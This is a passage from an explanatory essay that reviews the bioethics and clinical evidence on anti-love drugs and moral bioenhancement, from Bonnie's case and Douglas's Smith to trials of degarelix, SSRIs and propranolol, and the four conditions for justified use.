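# Anti-love drugs and moral bioenhancement as precedents for editing social drives

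## What are anti-love drugs and moral bioenhancement?

Anti-love drugs are drugs that a person takes to weaken lust, romantic attraction or attachment toward someone else. Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make a person's motives or conduct morally better, for example by lowering aggression or raising empathy. Ethicists have debated both since about 2008, in two literatures that share a prominent author, the philosopher Julian Savulescu.

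The leading example in the literature on anti-love drugs is Bonnie, a Canadian newlywed whose story the journalist Susan McClelland told in 2006. Early in the marriage, her husband beat her and broke one of her fingers, then wept and apologised, and she stayed. As the violence got worse, part of her wanted to leave, but she fell in love with him again each time he turned remorseful and sweet. In *If I Could Just Stop Loving You*, Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues (2013) asked whether someone in her position could be justified in taking a drug that dissolved the bond, though no such drug existed for Bonnie.

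Between 2013 and 2021, men in New South Wales who wanted a drug to curb their violent temper could join a trial of sertraline, a common antidepressant, if they had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on a test of impulsiveness. Magistrates, lawyers and corrections officers referred some of them, and others could volunteer after seeing a notice in a court building or on the trial's website. Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, randomly assigned 630 of these men to a year of sertraline or placebo. In both groups, between 22 and 23% committed a violent offence within 12 months that led to a conviction. About two thirds of the men had dropped out by then, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering sertraline than about the effect of taking it.

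Philosophers usually discuss a simpler case. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) imagines a man called Smith who can take a pill that weakens a bad emotion, such as an impulse to violence. Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons, and the pill has no side effects.

### Social drives

Social drives are motives directed at other people. Bonnie's love and a violent man's temper are examples, as are compassion and the wish for approval, but hunger is not. Douglas defines a motive as a mental or neural state or process that will cause a person to act if no opposing motive prevents it. Bonnie had a motive to leave, but her opposing motive to stay repeatedly prevented her from acting on it.

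A social drive has an inborn basis, called a social instinct, but upbringing, beliefs and culture shape it too. In *Love Drugs*, Earp and Savulescu (2020) make this point about love, which they describe as having biological and psychosocial sides that can each alter the other. Their example is Oedipus, whose desire for Jocasta would presumably end, without any drug, once he learned that she was his mother.

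The distinction between empathy and compassion matters for judging either kind of drug. Empathy is feeling what one believes another person feels, while compassion is concern for another's welfare, which does not require sharing the feeling. A parent who calmly holds a screaming child still for a vaccination feels compassion but, at that moment, little empathy.

The other distinction, which philosophers usually credit to Harry Frankfurt, is between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something other than one's own desires, such as being with a certain man. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting to stop loving him. Earp and colleagues read Bonnie's story as a conflict between the two, in which she had a second-order desire to leave but a first-order bond prevented it.

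### What an anti-love drug would act on

"Love" is too broad a word to name the target of a drug. Earp and colleagues grant that it has no authoritative definition, and they sort the possible drugs with a model from the anthropologist Helen Fisher, who with colleagues divided the biology of love into three systems that evolved among mammals:

- **Lust** is the craving for sexual gratification. It promotes mating with a range of possible partners, and in both sexes it depends largely on oestrogen and testosterone.
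- **Attraction** narrows that interest to a preferred partner. It brings exhilaration and intrusive thoughts about the person, and Fisher associates it mainly with adrenaline, dopamine and serotonin.
- **Attachment** is the lasting bond to a particular person, with feelings of calm and security. The main chemicals here are oxytocin and vasopressin.

The evolutionary explanation for attachment is that human infants, with their large, slow-growing brains, are helpless for years, and parents who stayed together through that period left more surviving offspring. The bond between adults seems to have developed from an older one between mothers and infants.

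These systems can run separately. A man can be attached to his wife, infatuated with a colleague and in lust with a stranger in the same week. So a drug could in principle remove one and leave the others, and a drug aimed at the wrong one would be useless. Eliminating Bonnie's libido would probably not have helped her leave, because her trouble was attachment, perhaps with renewed attraction whenever her husband was charming.

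The chemical systems are harder to separate than the psychological ones, though. Testosterone can stimulate the production of vasopressin, and oxytocin can change activity in the dopamine pathways, so a drug meant for one system may disturb another, and the effect may vary from person to person.

Fisher's is one of several biological models of love. Earp and colleagues call their choice of it fairly arbitrary and list some alternatives. Phillip Shaver and Mario Mikulincer also propose three systems, but theirs are attachment, caregiving and sex. Douglas Kenrick treats love as a set of decision-making biases that evolved to serve genetic interests, and another group drops the word "love" altogether. By 2020 Earp and Savulescu were describing the division into lust, attraction and attachment as the most prominent account, though prominence doesn't establish that it is true. The choice of model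 makes some difference because Fisher's doesn't treat caregiving, which is close to compassion, as a separate system. Someone working only from Fisher's model could therefore overlook a drug's effect on caregiving.

Earp and colleagues expect that different drugs would be used to prevent an unwanted love (a "vaccine"), counter an existing one (an "antidote"), and erase memories of one already over. They use the wider term "anti-love biotechnology" to include methods other than drugs. They claim that changing brain chemistry changes feelings of love in roughly regular ways, but not that love is only brain chemistry. The ethical question depends only on the weaker claim.

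A reviewer of the 2013 paper objected that what Bonnie felt was never love, noting that a psychiatrist might call it an obsessive attachment or a mental disorder. The paper replies that the label settles very little, since one would still have to ask whether the feeling is harmful, why, and what might relieve it. That seems right, because if Bonnie wants to be rid of the feeling, her reasons are the same whatever it is called.

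### What counts as a moral improvement

Moral bioenhancement is harder to define, because any definition has to use the word "moral" or something like it. Forsberg and Douglas, in *Moral enhancement*, describe moral enhancement as an attempt to improve a person morally, for instance by getting them to do the right thing, or act from the right motives, more often. The biomedical version includes drugs to reduce aggression, suppress unconscious racial bias or increase empathy.

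A treatment can improve conduct without changing motives, as when a strong sedative keeps a violent man from attacking anyone. The main result in the sertraline trial was a count of convicted offences, which is a measure of conduct. Douglas's 2008 paper is only about motives. He says a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her morally better future motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had.

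The formula includes the words "taken together" because a change can improve one motive and spoil another, so the test is whether a person's motives improve as a whole. Douglas allows that impulsive aggression may be the right response when a bystander sees someone attacked in the street, so a man who lost all of it would lose something of value. The improvement must be reasonably expected, but it need not happen, since otherwise nobody could tell beforehand whether a given pill was a moral enhancement. The formula also covers any method, so a woman can meet it by reflecting on her temper or by taking a drug. The prefix "bio" only picks out the biomedical methods.

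The major moral theories would disagree about which motives are better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015). A follower of Kant would want a stronger capacity to test one's motives against moral law, a follower of Aristotle would want more practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume might want more empathy or sympathy. The answer also depends on the person. Douglas notes that more sympathy might improve someone who feels little of it, but probably not someone already overwhelmed by it. He tries to avoid the disagreement among theories by looking for emotions that would sometimes be worth reducing under every plausible theory, and he proposes racial aversion and the impulse to violence.

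The word "enhancement" is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in standard usage, an enhancement is a biomedical intervention that goes beyond restoring or sustaining health. By that definition, giving sertraline to a violent man is an enhancement only if his temper is not a disorder, which people could dispute at length. The broader definition given at the start avoids this problem because it covers any biomedical means of moral improvement. Earp and colleagues similarly think that the case for treating a harmful attachment to someone should rest on harm and well-being, however disease is defined.

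### The two literatures

The modern discussion of love drugs began with proposals to strengthen love. In *Neuroenhancement of love and marriage*, Savulescu and Sandberg (2008) reviewed the biology of lust, attraction and attachment and argued that biological interventions could be an important addition to psychological and social help for couples. They based their case on marital autonomy, which *Love and other drugs, or why parents should chemically enhance their marriages* (2012) explains as the principle that couples should be free to shape their relationship in whatever way suits them, including with chemicals. A couple might, for example, inhale oxytocin as a nasal spray with a marriage counsellor present. *Should you take ecstasy to improve your marriage* (2012), which they wrote with Brian Earp, explains that by "love drugs" they meant drugs that could strengthen the bond between romantic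 partners. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2012) went further and suggested that couples with children may sometimes have an obligation to use them.

Writing in *Nature* in 2009, the neurobiologist Larry Young described love as emerging from a mixture of ancient brain chemicals and speculated that drugs to increase or diminish it might not be far off. Earp and colleagues credit him with planting the idea of a chemical cure for love. In 2013, they published an ethical framework under which the voluntary use of anti-love biotechnology could be justified in some cases. The 2020 book by Earp and Savulescu covers both love drugs and anti-love drugs.

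Two papers on moral bioenhancement appeared in the same 2008 issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. In one, Douglas sought only to answer a common objection, that enhancement would benefit the enhanced at everyone else's expense. He offered moral enhancement as a counterexample, since other people generally gain when someone's motives improve. He described a hypothetical man named Smith who could take a pill to improve his motives, and concluded that it would probably be permissible for Smith to take it.

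The other paper, by Ingmar Persson and Savulescu, was about the survival of humanity. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* summarises its argument that technology has advanced faster than our moral psychology, which still favours the near future and one's own circle, and that this mismatch endangers the species. Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, attacked the proposal as a manifesto for making moral enhancement compulsory. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that traditional moral education is probably not enough to avert catastrophe, and they expanded their case into a book, *Unfit for the Future*, in 2012. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the later interest in the subject to that book.

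Douglas is therefore answering a different question from Persson and Savulescu. Persson and Savulescu judge the motives of the whole species on behalf of everyone those motives endanger. Douglas's Smith is the closer parallel to Bonnie because he judges his own motives and decides for himself.

### The question that joins them

People have long judged their own feelings toward others and tried to change them. Ovid wrote a long poem of advice on falling out of love. The literature on anti-love drugs and moral bioenhancement contains the best-documented discussions of people who judge one of their own social drives and ask for a direct way to change it. These discussions may therefore give some idea of which social drives a self-editing mind would keep, and why. A self-editing mind is one that can add, remove, weaken or strengthen its own motives directly.

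Most of the evidence is either hypothetical or concerns blunt drugs. Smith is fictional, and Douglas stipulates that his pill has no side effects. Bonnie is a real person, but she never had a pill to accept or refuse, and Earp and colleagues say only that she would conceivably have wanted one. They describe the means available in 2013 as blunt and haphazard, and some of what they discuss as speculative. The men in the sertraline trial did choose whether to take a real drug, but it affects far more than temper, and some of them came to the trial through a magistrate or a corrections officer.

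The choice of cases also biases the literature. Philosophers who want a clear example look for a drive that is ruining someone's life, so they often write about attachments to violent husbands and rarely about people who are content with the affection they feel for a sister or a friend. Savulescu and Sandberg's couples are a partial exception, since they would take a drug to make their attachment last.

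## Can drugs weaken love or attachment?

Drugs can lower lust, and doctors already prescribe some of them for that purpose. There is much less evidence that any drug weakens romantic attraction, and the best experiments on attachment used voles. Nobody has yet produced a drug that removes love for one chosen person.

### Lust

Many ordinary medicines reduce sexual desire as a side effect. Earp and colleagues list opiates, statins, almost all blood pressure pills, the hair-loss drug finasteride and selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), antidepressants such as sertraline. The strongest drugs suppress testosterone. The brain releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH), which prompts the pituitary gland to release luteinising hormone, which prompts the testes to make testosterone. Leuprolide imitates GnRH so persistently that the receptors stop responding. Testosterone rises at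 first, which may temporarily increase libido and aggression, and then falls. Degarelix, a newer drug for prostate cancer, blocks the receptors and lowers testosterone to the level of castration within three days, without the initial rise.

Krueger and Kaplan (2001), in *Depot-leuprolide acetate for treatment of paraphilias*, described 12 patients who took leuprolide for between six months and five years. Most had paraphilic disorders, which are unusual sexual interests that cause distress or harm. The patients reported that their unwanted interests and behaviour fell significantly, but there was no comparison group. Krueger and Kaplan called the drug well tolerated, apart from bone loss in the three patients who took it long term. Earp and colleagues take a grimmer view of the same cases, counting a complication in every patient, from nausea to the complete loss of erections, and noting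 that some lost all sexual interest and became severely depressed. These effects might be tolerable to a man who is afraid of committing a crime, but probably not to someone who only wants to get over an ex.

Better evidence came from a randomised trial in Sweden, reported in *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave a single dose of degarelix to half of the 52 men, who had all sought help for paedophilic disorder, and a placebo to the rest. Neither the men nor their assessors knew who had received which. The main outcome was a risk score from 0 to 15, which combined attraction to children, sexual preoccupation, poor self-control, low empathy and the man's own estimate of what he might do. After two weeks the average score fell from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6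 on placebo. The average fall on degarelix was smaller than the five points the researchers had decided beforehand would be clinically significant. At ten weeks, though, 15 of the 26 men assigned to degarelix said they were not attracted to minors, against 3 of the 26 on placebo.

The exact size of that gap is uncertain. The men reported on themselves, and nobody has checked the risk score against actual rates of abuse. Injection-site reactions occurred in 22 of 25 men on degarelix and only one of 26 on placebo, so many participants could probably guess which they had received. By chance, the placebo group also had nine men attracted exclusively to prepubescent children, while the degarelix group had only two, and such men may be less likely to report that the attraction has gone. But testosterone fell to castration levels in every treated man the researchers tested, and so large a difference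 in reported desire is unlikely to come entirely from participants' guesses and the chance imbalance between the groups.

Two of the 25 men on degarelix went to hospital with increased suicidal thoughts, although the groups did not differ significantly in suicidality overall. At ten weeks, 15 men in the degarelix group said they would like another injection and nine said they would not.

The drug's effect was only partly selective. Scores for empathy and self-control barely changed, but the drug lowered sexual desire in general as well as the desire that the men wanted to lose. Landgren, Olsson and colleagues (2022) analysed the same trial further in *Effects of Testosterone Suppression on Desire, Hypersexuality, and Sexual Interest in Children* and found that, at ten weeks, overall sexual desire was about 1.3 standard deviations lower on degarelix than on placebo, a very large effect.

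A few results suggest that the drugs can be partly selective. Two of Krueger and Kaplan's patients said they had lost or reduced the unwanted interest while keeping an ordinary interest in adults. In an older study, *Medroxyprogesterone Treatment for Paraphiliacs*, men on another testosterone-lowering drug reported that it suppressed their deviant behaviour within a median of two weeks at most, whereas ordinary sexual behaviour took between two and ten weeks to be suppressed. A low dose or a short course might therefore remove the deviant behaviour and spare some of the ordinary behaviour. But this selectivity is between kinds of partner or kinds of act, and nothing in these studies suggests that a man could stop desiring one woman and go on desiring another.

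Weaker drugs also reduce sexual preoccupation, though the evidence for them is poorer. *Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 years of voluntary treatment in English and Welsh prisons. In the most recent evaluation, sexual compulsivity scores fell over three months by 29.5% among men on anti-androgens, which counter testosterone, and by 31.4% among men on SSRIs, but did not change significantly among men who took neither. These results don't show that SSRIs are as strong as anti-androgens, because nobody assigned the drugs at random. The prescribing guidelines recommend SSRIs for men troubled by sexual rumination and anti-androgens for men with a very high sex drive, so the two groups probably started with different problems.

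*Randomised controlled trial of fluoxetine versus naltrexone in compulsive sexual behaviour disorder* (Savard, Piwowar and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 79 men and one woman to either fluoxetine, an SSRI, or naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors and is normally used to treat alcohol dependence. After eight weeks, scores on a 24-point scale had fallen by about 7 points on fluoxetine and 8.5 on naltrexone, with no significant difference. The participants knew which drug they were taking and there was no placebo group, so some of the improvement may have come from expectation or from regular contact with a clinic.

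In the same trial, scores in the naltrexone group rose again by 2.7 points in the six weeks after treatment stopped. The rise in the fluoxetine group was similar but not statistically significant. Many people would probably have to stay on such a drug to keep its full effect, which may reassure those who might change their mind but is a drawback for anyone who wants to end a feeling for good. The physical side effects of anti-androgens usually reverse within four to eight weeks of stopping, according to *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences*. Some SSRIs may be exceptions, since Winder and colleagues mention emerging evidence of sexual problems that persist after people stop taking them.

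These trials mainly measured desire and risk, so it is hard to learn anything from them about love. When Landgren and colleagues interviewed their participants, four men on degarelix and two on placebo mentioned relationship problems. Those numbers are too small to show whether losing desire had weakened anyone's affection for a partner.

### Attraction

The argument for a drug against romantic attraction begins with the resemblance between early love and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People who have just fallen in love think constantly about one person and dwell on tiny details, much as people with OCD do with germs or locks. To find out whether the resemblance was also chemical, Marazziti and colleagues (1999) took blood from 20 people who were in the intense first stage of love but had not yet had sex with their partner. They measured the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries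 serotonin back into cells. Its levels in the lovers' platelets were lower than in healthy controls and about as low as in patients with OCD. When the researchers retested the lovers 12 to 18 months later, the levels had returned to normal and the obsessive thinking had disappeared.

SSRIs block the serotonin transporter and are the most reliable drugs for OCD. Earp and colleagues infer that SSRIs might dampen at least the obsessive side of a new romance.

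That is a reasonable guess, but platelets may not reflect what happens in the brain, and many things besides serotonin change in the first year of a relationship. Langeslag (2024), in *Refuting Six Misconceptions about Romantic Love*, also cites a contrary study, in which women in love had higher blood serotonin than women who were not, and women with higher serotonin thought about the beloved more obsessively. Blood serotonin and platelet transporter levels are different measurements, so both findings could be right. Together, though, they make it hard to claim that love is a state of low serotonin that an SSRI would correct.

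The evidence on dopamine has a similar weakness. Several brain-scanning studies have found that regions rich in dopamine become more active when people look at a picture of the person they love, but this activity doesn't establish that the regions are releasing dopamine. Langeslag knew of only one study that had measured dopamine directly, and it found extra release in parts of the frontal cortex but not in the regions where researchers expected it. She adds that a love pill would require proof that changing the level of a neurotransmitter or hormone changes how much in love someone is. As of 2024, she thought the field was still far from understanding such a causal relationship.

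A second argument is that SSRIs dull emotion in general, and would therefore dull attraction too. They can interfere with the release of dopamine, which might reduce the euphoria of early love. Earp and colleagues also cite a finding by Opbroek and colleagues (2002) that 80% of patients on SSRIs reported less ability to cry, worry, become angry or care about other people's feelings. Opbroek's sample was 15 patients, all of whom already had sexual side effects from the drug, though people often repeat the figure as if it described SSRI users generally. Patients whose libido has dropped on an SSRI may well have lost some of their other feelings too, so we can't infer from the study how common blunting is among everyone who takes one.

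It does suggest that blunting, where it occurs, is broad. A person who cares less about others' feelings presumably cares less about her friends' and children's feelings too, not just those of the man she is trying to forget. An SSRI might therefore weaken compassion and empathy along with attraction. Earp and colleagues point out, though, that some loss of romantic feeling may be part of the aim for someone trying to detach.

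One natural process, the Westermarck effect, blocks sexual attraction to particular people without blocking it toward everyone. People who live closely together in the first years of life usually don't find each other sexually attractive as adults, even when they are unrelated. The effect is named after the anthropologist who described it in 1891, and researchers have observed it among children raised together on Israeli kibbutzim and in arranged marriages where the girl grew up alongside her future husband. If there is a sensitive period during which the brain learns whom to exclude, a drug might conceivably reopen it, so that an adult could come to see a current partner the way most people see a sibling. Companionable affection would probably survive. Earp and colleagues say no such treatment is feasible, and since the mechanism of the effect is unknown, it is unclear what the drug would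 act on.

### Attachment

The best evidence on attachment comes from prairie voles, small rodents of the central United States. They are among the 3 to 5% of mammal species that live in monogamous pairs. A pair shares a nest, raises its pups together and drives off strangers. If one dies, the survivor will not accept a new mate.

In these voles, mating normally creates the bond. It releases oxytocin and vasopressin, which help the vole recognise a particular individual, and dopamine, which makes that individual rewarding. Experimenters can produce a bond without mating by infusing oxytocin into a female's brain or vasopressin into a male's.

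Drugs can also prevent a bond from forming. Liu and Wang (2003) gave female prairie voles a drug that blocked either oxytocin or dopamine. The females still mated, but afterwards they showed no preference for the male they had mated with. The experiments indicated that a female forms a bond only if both chemicals act together in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward.

This is a "vaccine" in Earp and colleagues' sense, since it stops an attachment from forming, but Bonnie needed an "antidote" to an existing one. Aragona and colleagues (2005) came closest to testing an antidote when they injected a dopamine blocker into the nucleus accumbens of males that had already bonded. The males no longer guarded their mates in the usual way and became more receptive to unfamiliar females. This may not amount to falling out of love, since a male could stop attacking strangers and still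 prefer his mate to all of them.

Berendzen and colleagues (2023) later bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the animals still formed pair bonds. Voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another route to bonding, in which case a blocker might still work on an adult, whose brain has had no chance to compensate. Alternatively, the drugs in the earlier experiments may have acted on something besides the oxytocin receptor, in which case nobody yet knows what a human version should block. Either way, the result counts against the popular idea that oxytocin alone produces attachment, and against any plan to end a couple's attachment by removing it.

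There is almost no direct evidence in people. As of 2013, Earp and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how blocking oxytocin, vasopressin or dopamine affects an adult's romantic attachment. They thought the vole findings supported a clear prediction, because evolution tends to conserve such systems. Most human experiments have instead added oxytocin. In one, men in relationships who had inhaled it stood further away from an attractive female experimenter, while single men did not.

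In *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment*, Herissone-Kelly (2022) objects that experiments like this one don't measure attachment. On his account, attachment is a disposition, a settled tendency to think about, feel toward and treat a particular person in certain ways. It continues while someone is asleep or busy and feeling nothing. Helen Fisher and others describe it as a drive or a set of warm feelings, so they treat a change in the feelings as a change in the attachment. Herissone-Kelly thinks that much of the human evidence shows only that oxytocin alters what he calls the trappings of attachment. He accepts that the prairie voles' bonds are genuine attachments.

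He objects to drugs meant to strengthen love, but his objection applies at least as well to anti-love drugs. A drug could suppress Bonnie's warm feelings toward her husband for as long as she took it and leave the disposition in place, much as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile. She could test this by stopping the drug. If the feelings came back, the drug had only masked her attachment. It might still help her a lot, because a few months without the feelings could be long enough to move out.

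Treatments for addiction might also weaken attachment. Burkett and Young (2012) reviewed nearly 400 studies and concluded that the brain mechanisms behind social bonds overlap with those behind drug addiction. On that view, a person can become addicted to another person. Naltrexone is an obvious candidate, but Savard and colleagues tested it as a treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour. Craving for sex is different from attachment to a partner, so a good result for one would be weak evidence about the other.

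### Painful memories

A drug might also act on the memories that keep a bond painful, without changing the bond itself. Propranolol, which doctors sometimes use for post-traumatic stress disorder, seems to blunt the emotion attached to a memory without erasing it, by interfering with how the brain stores the memory, or stores it again after recall. Earp and colleagues compare this to Capgras delusion, a rare condition in which a patient recognises his wife's face but has none of the usual emotional response to it, and concludes that an impostor has replaced her. They speculate that an anti-love drug might break the same link between recognition and feeling without causing the delusion.

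Lonergan and colleagues (2022) tried propranolol on people who were suffering after a romantic betrayal. Participants took the drug and then recalled the betrayal, so that the memory would be active while the drug was working. Their distress eased during treatment. But the trial had no separate control group, and people tend to recover from heartbreak with time, particularly if someone listens to them talk about it. Separating the drug's effect from other causes of recovery would require a placebo group that went through the same sessions.

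The design is still interesting because its selectivity comes from recalling a particular event at a particular time. Propranolol acts throughout the body, and nothing in its chemistry targets a particular former partner. If researchers ever find a treatment that weakens love for a single person, it may well have to combine an unselective drug with recall of a specific memory. However, Lonergan's participants wanted relief from distress, and people can stop reliving a betrayal while still loving the person who betrayed them.

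### Love for one person

Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, says that no existing intervention quells lust, attraction and attachment toward one person, and he bases his ethical argument on an imagined drug that would. Langeslag, who is more pessimistic than most of the ethicists, thinks a safe and effective love pill may be feasible some day but is not near. One of her reasons is that such a drug would be hard to target. A married man with a crush on a colleague might want to lose the crush and keep his love for his wife, but both feelings presumably involve dopamine and serotonin. These are also involved in movement, sleep and appetite, among other things, so any drug that changed their levels enough to alter love could have unwelcome effects elsewhere.

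This objection can be overstated. Bonnie was not trying to protect a second romance, and she might have accepted feeling less for everybody for a few months in return for getting out. For her, an unselective drug would be a problem mainly if it weakened her motives to leave along with her motive to stay. An SSRI might do that by making her less able to worry or become angry. Nobody has tested any of these drugs on people in her situation, so they could make leaving easier or harder.

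A method that involves no drug can already weaken feelings for one particular person. Langeslag reports experiments in which people deliberately thought about a former partner's faults or the bad side of the relationship. Their infatuation and attachment decreased, though they also felt worse. Distraction improved their mood but left their love as strong as before.

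## When is someone justified in taking a drug to end a love?

Earp and colleagues start with a love that everyone would agree is a problem, work out what would make it permissible to end that love with a drug, and then ask which other loves are similar enough. Their example is Bonnie. In the two months after the first beating, her husband, Rob, dislocated her shoulder several times, punched or kicked her if she refused a drink, and held her up by the ankles to bang her head on the living-room floor. She knew she needed to leave, but he kept winning her back with his remorse.

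### The four conditions

Earp and colleagues draw three conditions from Bonnie's story and add a fourth in reply to an objection:

1. Harm: the love is clearly harmful and needs to end one way or another.
2. Consent: the person wants the drug and takes it voluntarily.
3. Higher-order goals: the drug helps her to follow her considered goals instead of the feelings that conflict with them.
4. Necessity: she may be psychologically unable to overcome those feelings without it.

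They say a drug is most justified when all four conditions hold. Bonnie easily meets the conditions about harm and higher-order goals. Whether she meets the other two is a guess, since nobody could offer her such a drug or find out whether she would have managed without it.

Earp and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning covers a person with unwanted sexual desire for children, a married man who is falling for someone else against his will, and someone whose unrequited love is driving them to despair. It may also cover people who have already left a harmful relationship. They quote a woman who broke up with an abusive boyfriend and tried for ten months to date other men, but kept ending things with them because she wished she were back with him. Earp and colleagues are much warier of ending loves that do harm mainly because other people disapprove of them, such as same-sex or intercaste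 love.

The necessity condition addresses the objection that people should first try to get over someone in the usual ways, such as dwelling on his faults, avoiding him, deleting his emails and looking at fewer pictures of him. Earp and colleagues agree that these methods should generally come first, because they are probably safer than a drug and give a person more chance to deal with whatever else was wrong in her life. But some people may lack the willpower to make any progress without chemical help.

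Earp and colleagues doubt their own condition that the drug must be necessary. Suppose a man could get over a harmful love without a drug, but only after long and severe suffering, and he doubts the suffering would teach him anything. The condition would forbid him the drug because he could manage without it. Some bioethicists would accept that result because even terrible suffering can teach lessons nobody foresaw. Others reply that the usual methods also change brain chemistry, only less directly, and that suffering sometimes just crushes people. Earp and colleagues lean towards this reply. They borrow the philosopher Christopher Grau's point that even if people had a duty to experience the world's pain along with its joys, severe trauma could override it. They decline to say how bad the suffering must be, but they expect that Bonnie would have been justified in taking the drug long before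 Rob banged her head on the floor.

Earp and Savulescu relaxed the condition in their 2020 book, as Lopez-Cantero (2020) notes in *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice*. A person now meets it if she can't overcome her feelings without extraordinary costs, psychological or otherwise, which she reasonably judges unacceptable. This is an improvement because the reasons for trying other methods first were safety and the chance to learn something. Both are matters of degree, so it makes sense to weigh them against the harm of waiting. For Bonnie, that harm would be serious because she would be living with Rob while she tried everything else.

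The usual methods on the list all act on the feeling, but Bonnie's more urgent problem was the violence. In *The Medicalization of Love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2015) agree with their critics Diana Aurenque and Christopher McDougall that the first step in such a case is to alert the authorities and refer the woman to social and legal services. They present drugs as an addition to such help. The chapter *Chemical Breakups* in the 2020 book likewise pairs the drug with psychosocial measures. Earp and his co-authors are right to insist on this, because a drug might remove one of Bonnie's reasons for staying but would do nothing to restrain Rob, who might become more dangerous once his apologies stopped working.

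### A victim who wants to stay

Some women in Bonnie's position don't want to leave. A woman may cope with the violence by coming to see it as justified or even meaningful, or she may think the rest of the relationship makes some violence worth enduring. She wouldn't choose to take an anti-love drug, so someone else would have to make her take it.

The argument for doing so is a form of soft paternalism, which means acting in someone's best interests when her ability to decide is impaired. Earp and colleagues point out that even John Stuart Mill, a famous opponent of paternalism, thought it could be right to restrict a person's liberty if she lacked relevant information about what she was doing. They suggest that love might impair judgement too, and cite Marazziti and colleagues, who concluded from their serotonin study that being in love is literally not a normal state. Earp and colleagues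 would still require very strong evidence that the woman was incompetent to decide and at risk of serious, unambiguous harm.

Marazziti's study gives this argument very little support. Its participants had only fallen in love, and if that were enough to make someone incompetent, many people would be unable to consent to marriage. Better evidence would have to come from the woman herself, for instance if she could no longer remember or believe what her husband had done to her. If she describes the violence accurately and stays anyway, she may be making a terrible decision, but that doesn't prove she is incompetent.

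Earp and colleagues seem undecided about this case. In one passage they would allow only traditional methods of intervening against a victim's wishes, yet they conclude that intervention might be justified if her incapacity were unmistakable and the danger great enough. As Lopez-Cantero describes it, Earp and Savulescu's 2020 book has a similar tension. They write that giving anyone an anti-love drug without informed consent should be a crime under any condition, but also that there might be an argument for overruling a victim of undeniable, serious and persistent abuse. They would rather treat the abuser.

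Lopez-Cantero also raises a problem for the condition about higher-order goals. She imagines Claire, who is in Bonnie's situation but takes a drug to strengthen her love so that she will stop wanting to leave. Her abusive partner, Carl, may have talked her into it. The drug would end Claire's inner conflict, just as falling out of love would end Bonnie's. If the only aim were to bring a person's desires into agreement, Claire's drug would be as good as Bonnie's.

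Defenders of anti-love drugs are likely to say that the higher-order desire should take priority because it expresses what the person really wants. Lopez-Cantero answers that love itself changes people's higher-order desires, often for the better. In another of her examples, Pedro thinks rock climbing is a silly fashion until he falls in love with Ingrid, a keen climber. He goes along for her sake, and eventually climbing becomes part of what he considers a good life. Love can presumably also change what Claire wants on reflection, so those wishes are not a reliable guide to what she would want if Carl had no influence over her.

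The harm condition rules out Claire's drug, but only if harm is at least partly objective. Earp and Savulescu's 2020 version requires the feelings to be undesirable both objectively and from the person's own point of view. Lopez-Cantero thinks they can't consistently keep the objective part, because they also hold that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. But without it, none of the conditions would count against Claire's drug once Carl had persuaded her that her love was good for her. It seems better to keep the objective part and accept that a person can be wrong about whether a dislocated shoulder harms her.

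### Precommitment against weakness of will

Bonnie had already judged that she should leave, but she struggled to act on that judgement. Long bases his defence of anti-love drugs on this kind of difficulty, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. He distinguishes it from an ordinary change of mind. A diner who switches from one pizza to another at the last minute isn't weak-willed, but her companion is if he arrived determined to eat a salad and then orders a burger. He had made what the philosopher Richard Holton calls a resolution, an intention meant to withstand foreseeable contrary desires.

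Long uses an account of addiction by Nick Heather and Gabriel Segal to answer philosophers who deny that weakness of will is possible. Those philosophers would say that a woman who goes back to her ex must think it best at that moment. On Heather and Segal's account, a smoker who relapses has a reason to smoke, because he will enjoy the cigarette. But he has a more comprehensive reason to abstain, which takes into account that enjoyment and everything else he knows. He is weak-willed because he acts on the narrower reason. Similarly, Bonnie's love gave her a reason to stay, but she already knew that she loved Rob when she concluded that she should leave him.

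A person who can't trust her willpower can try to rely on it less by precommitting, which means acting now to make her later conduct follow her present preference. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without being lured to his death, so he blocked his sailors' ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. Gamblers precommit when they sign agreements that exclude them from betting. People who take disulfiram for alcohol use disorder can still drink, but they will feel ill if they do.

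Long notes that these methods leave the person's desire in place. Ulysses still longs to go to the Sirens but can't, and disulfiram doesn't reduce the craving for alcohol. An anti-love drug would instead prevent the desire to go back from forming. Long thinks this difference raises only a question about authenticity, which he believes he can answer.

An anti-love drug would be kinder than the rope that held Ulysses to the mast, because it would spare people the longing, but it would also make mistakes harder to notice. Ulysses could at least protest, and a man taking disulfiram can stop if he decides he would rather drink. Someone whose love has gone may not want it back, so she is unlikely to complain even if she was wrong to take the drug. Her lack of regret is therefore weak evidence that she chose well.

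### Brock's and Mill's objections

Long takes two objections from the wider debate about precommitment. The bioethicist Dan Brock calls precommitment a "tyranny of the present". He argues that autonomy includes being able to revise one's idea of a good life and act on the revised version, and that someone who binds her future self takes this ability away. He makes an exception if the later decision is defective in some way.

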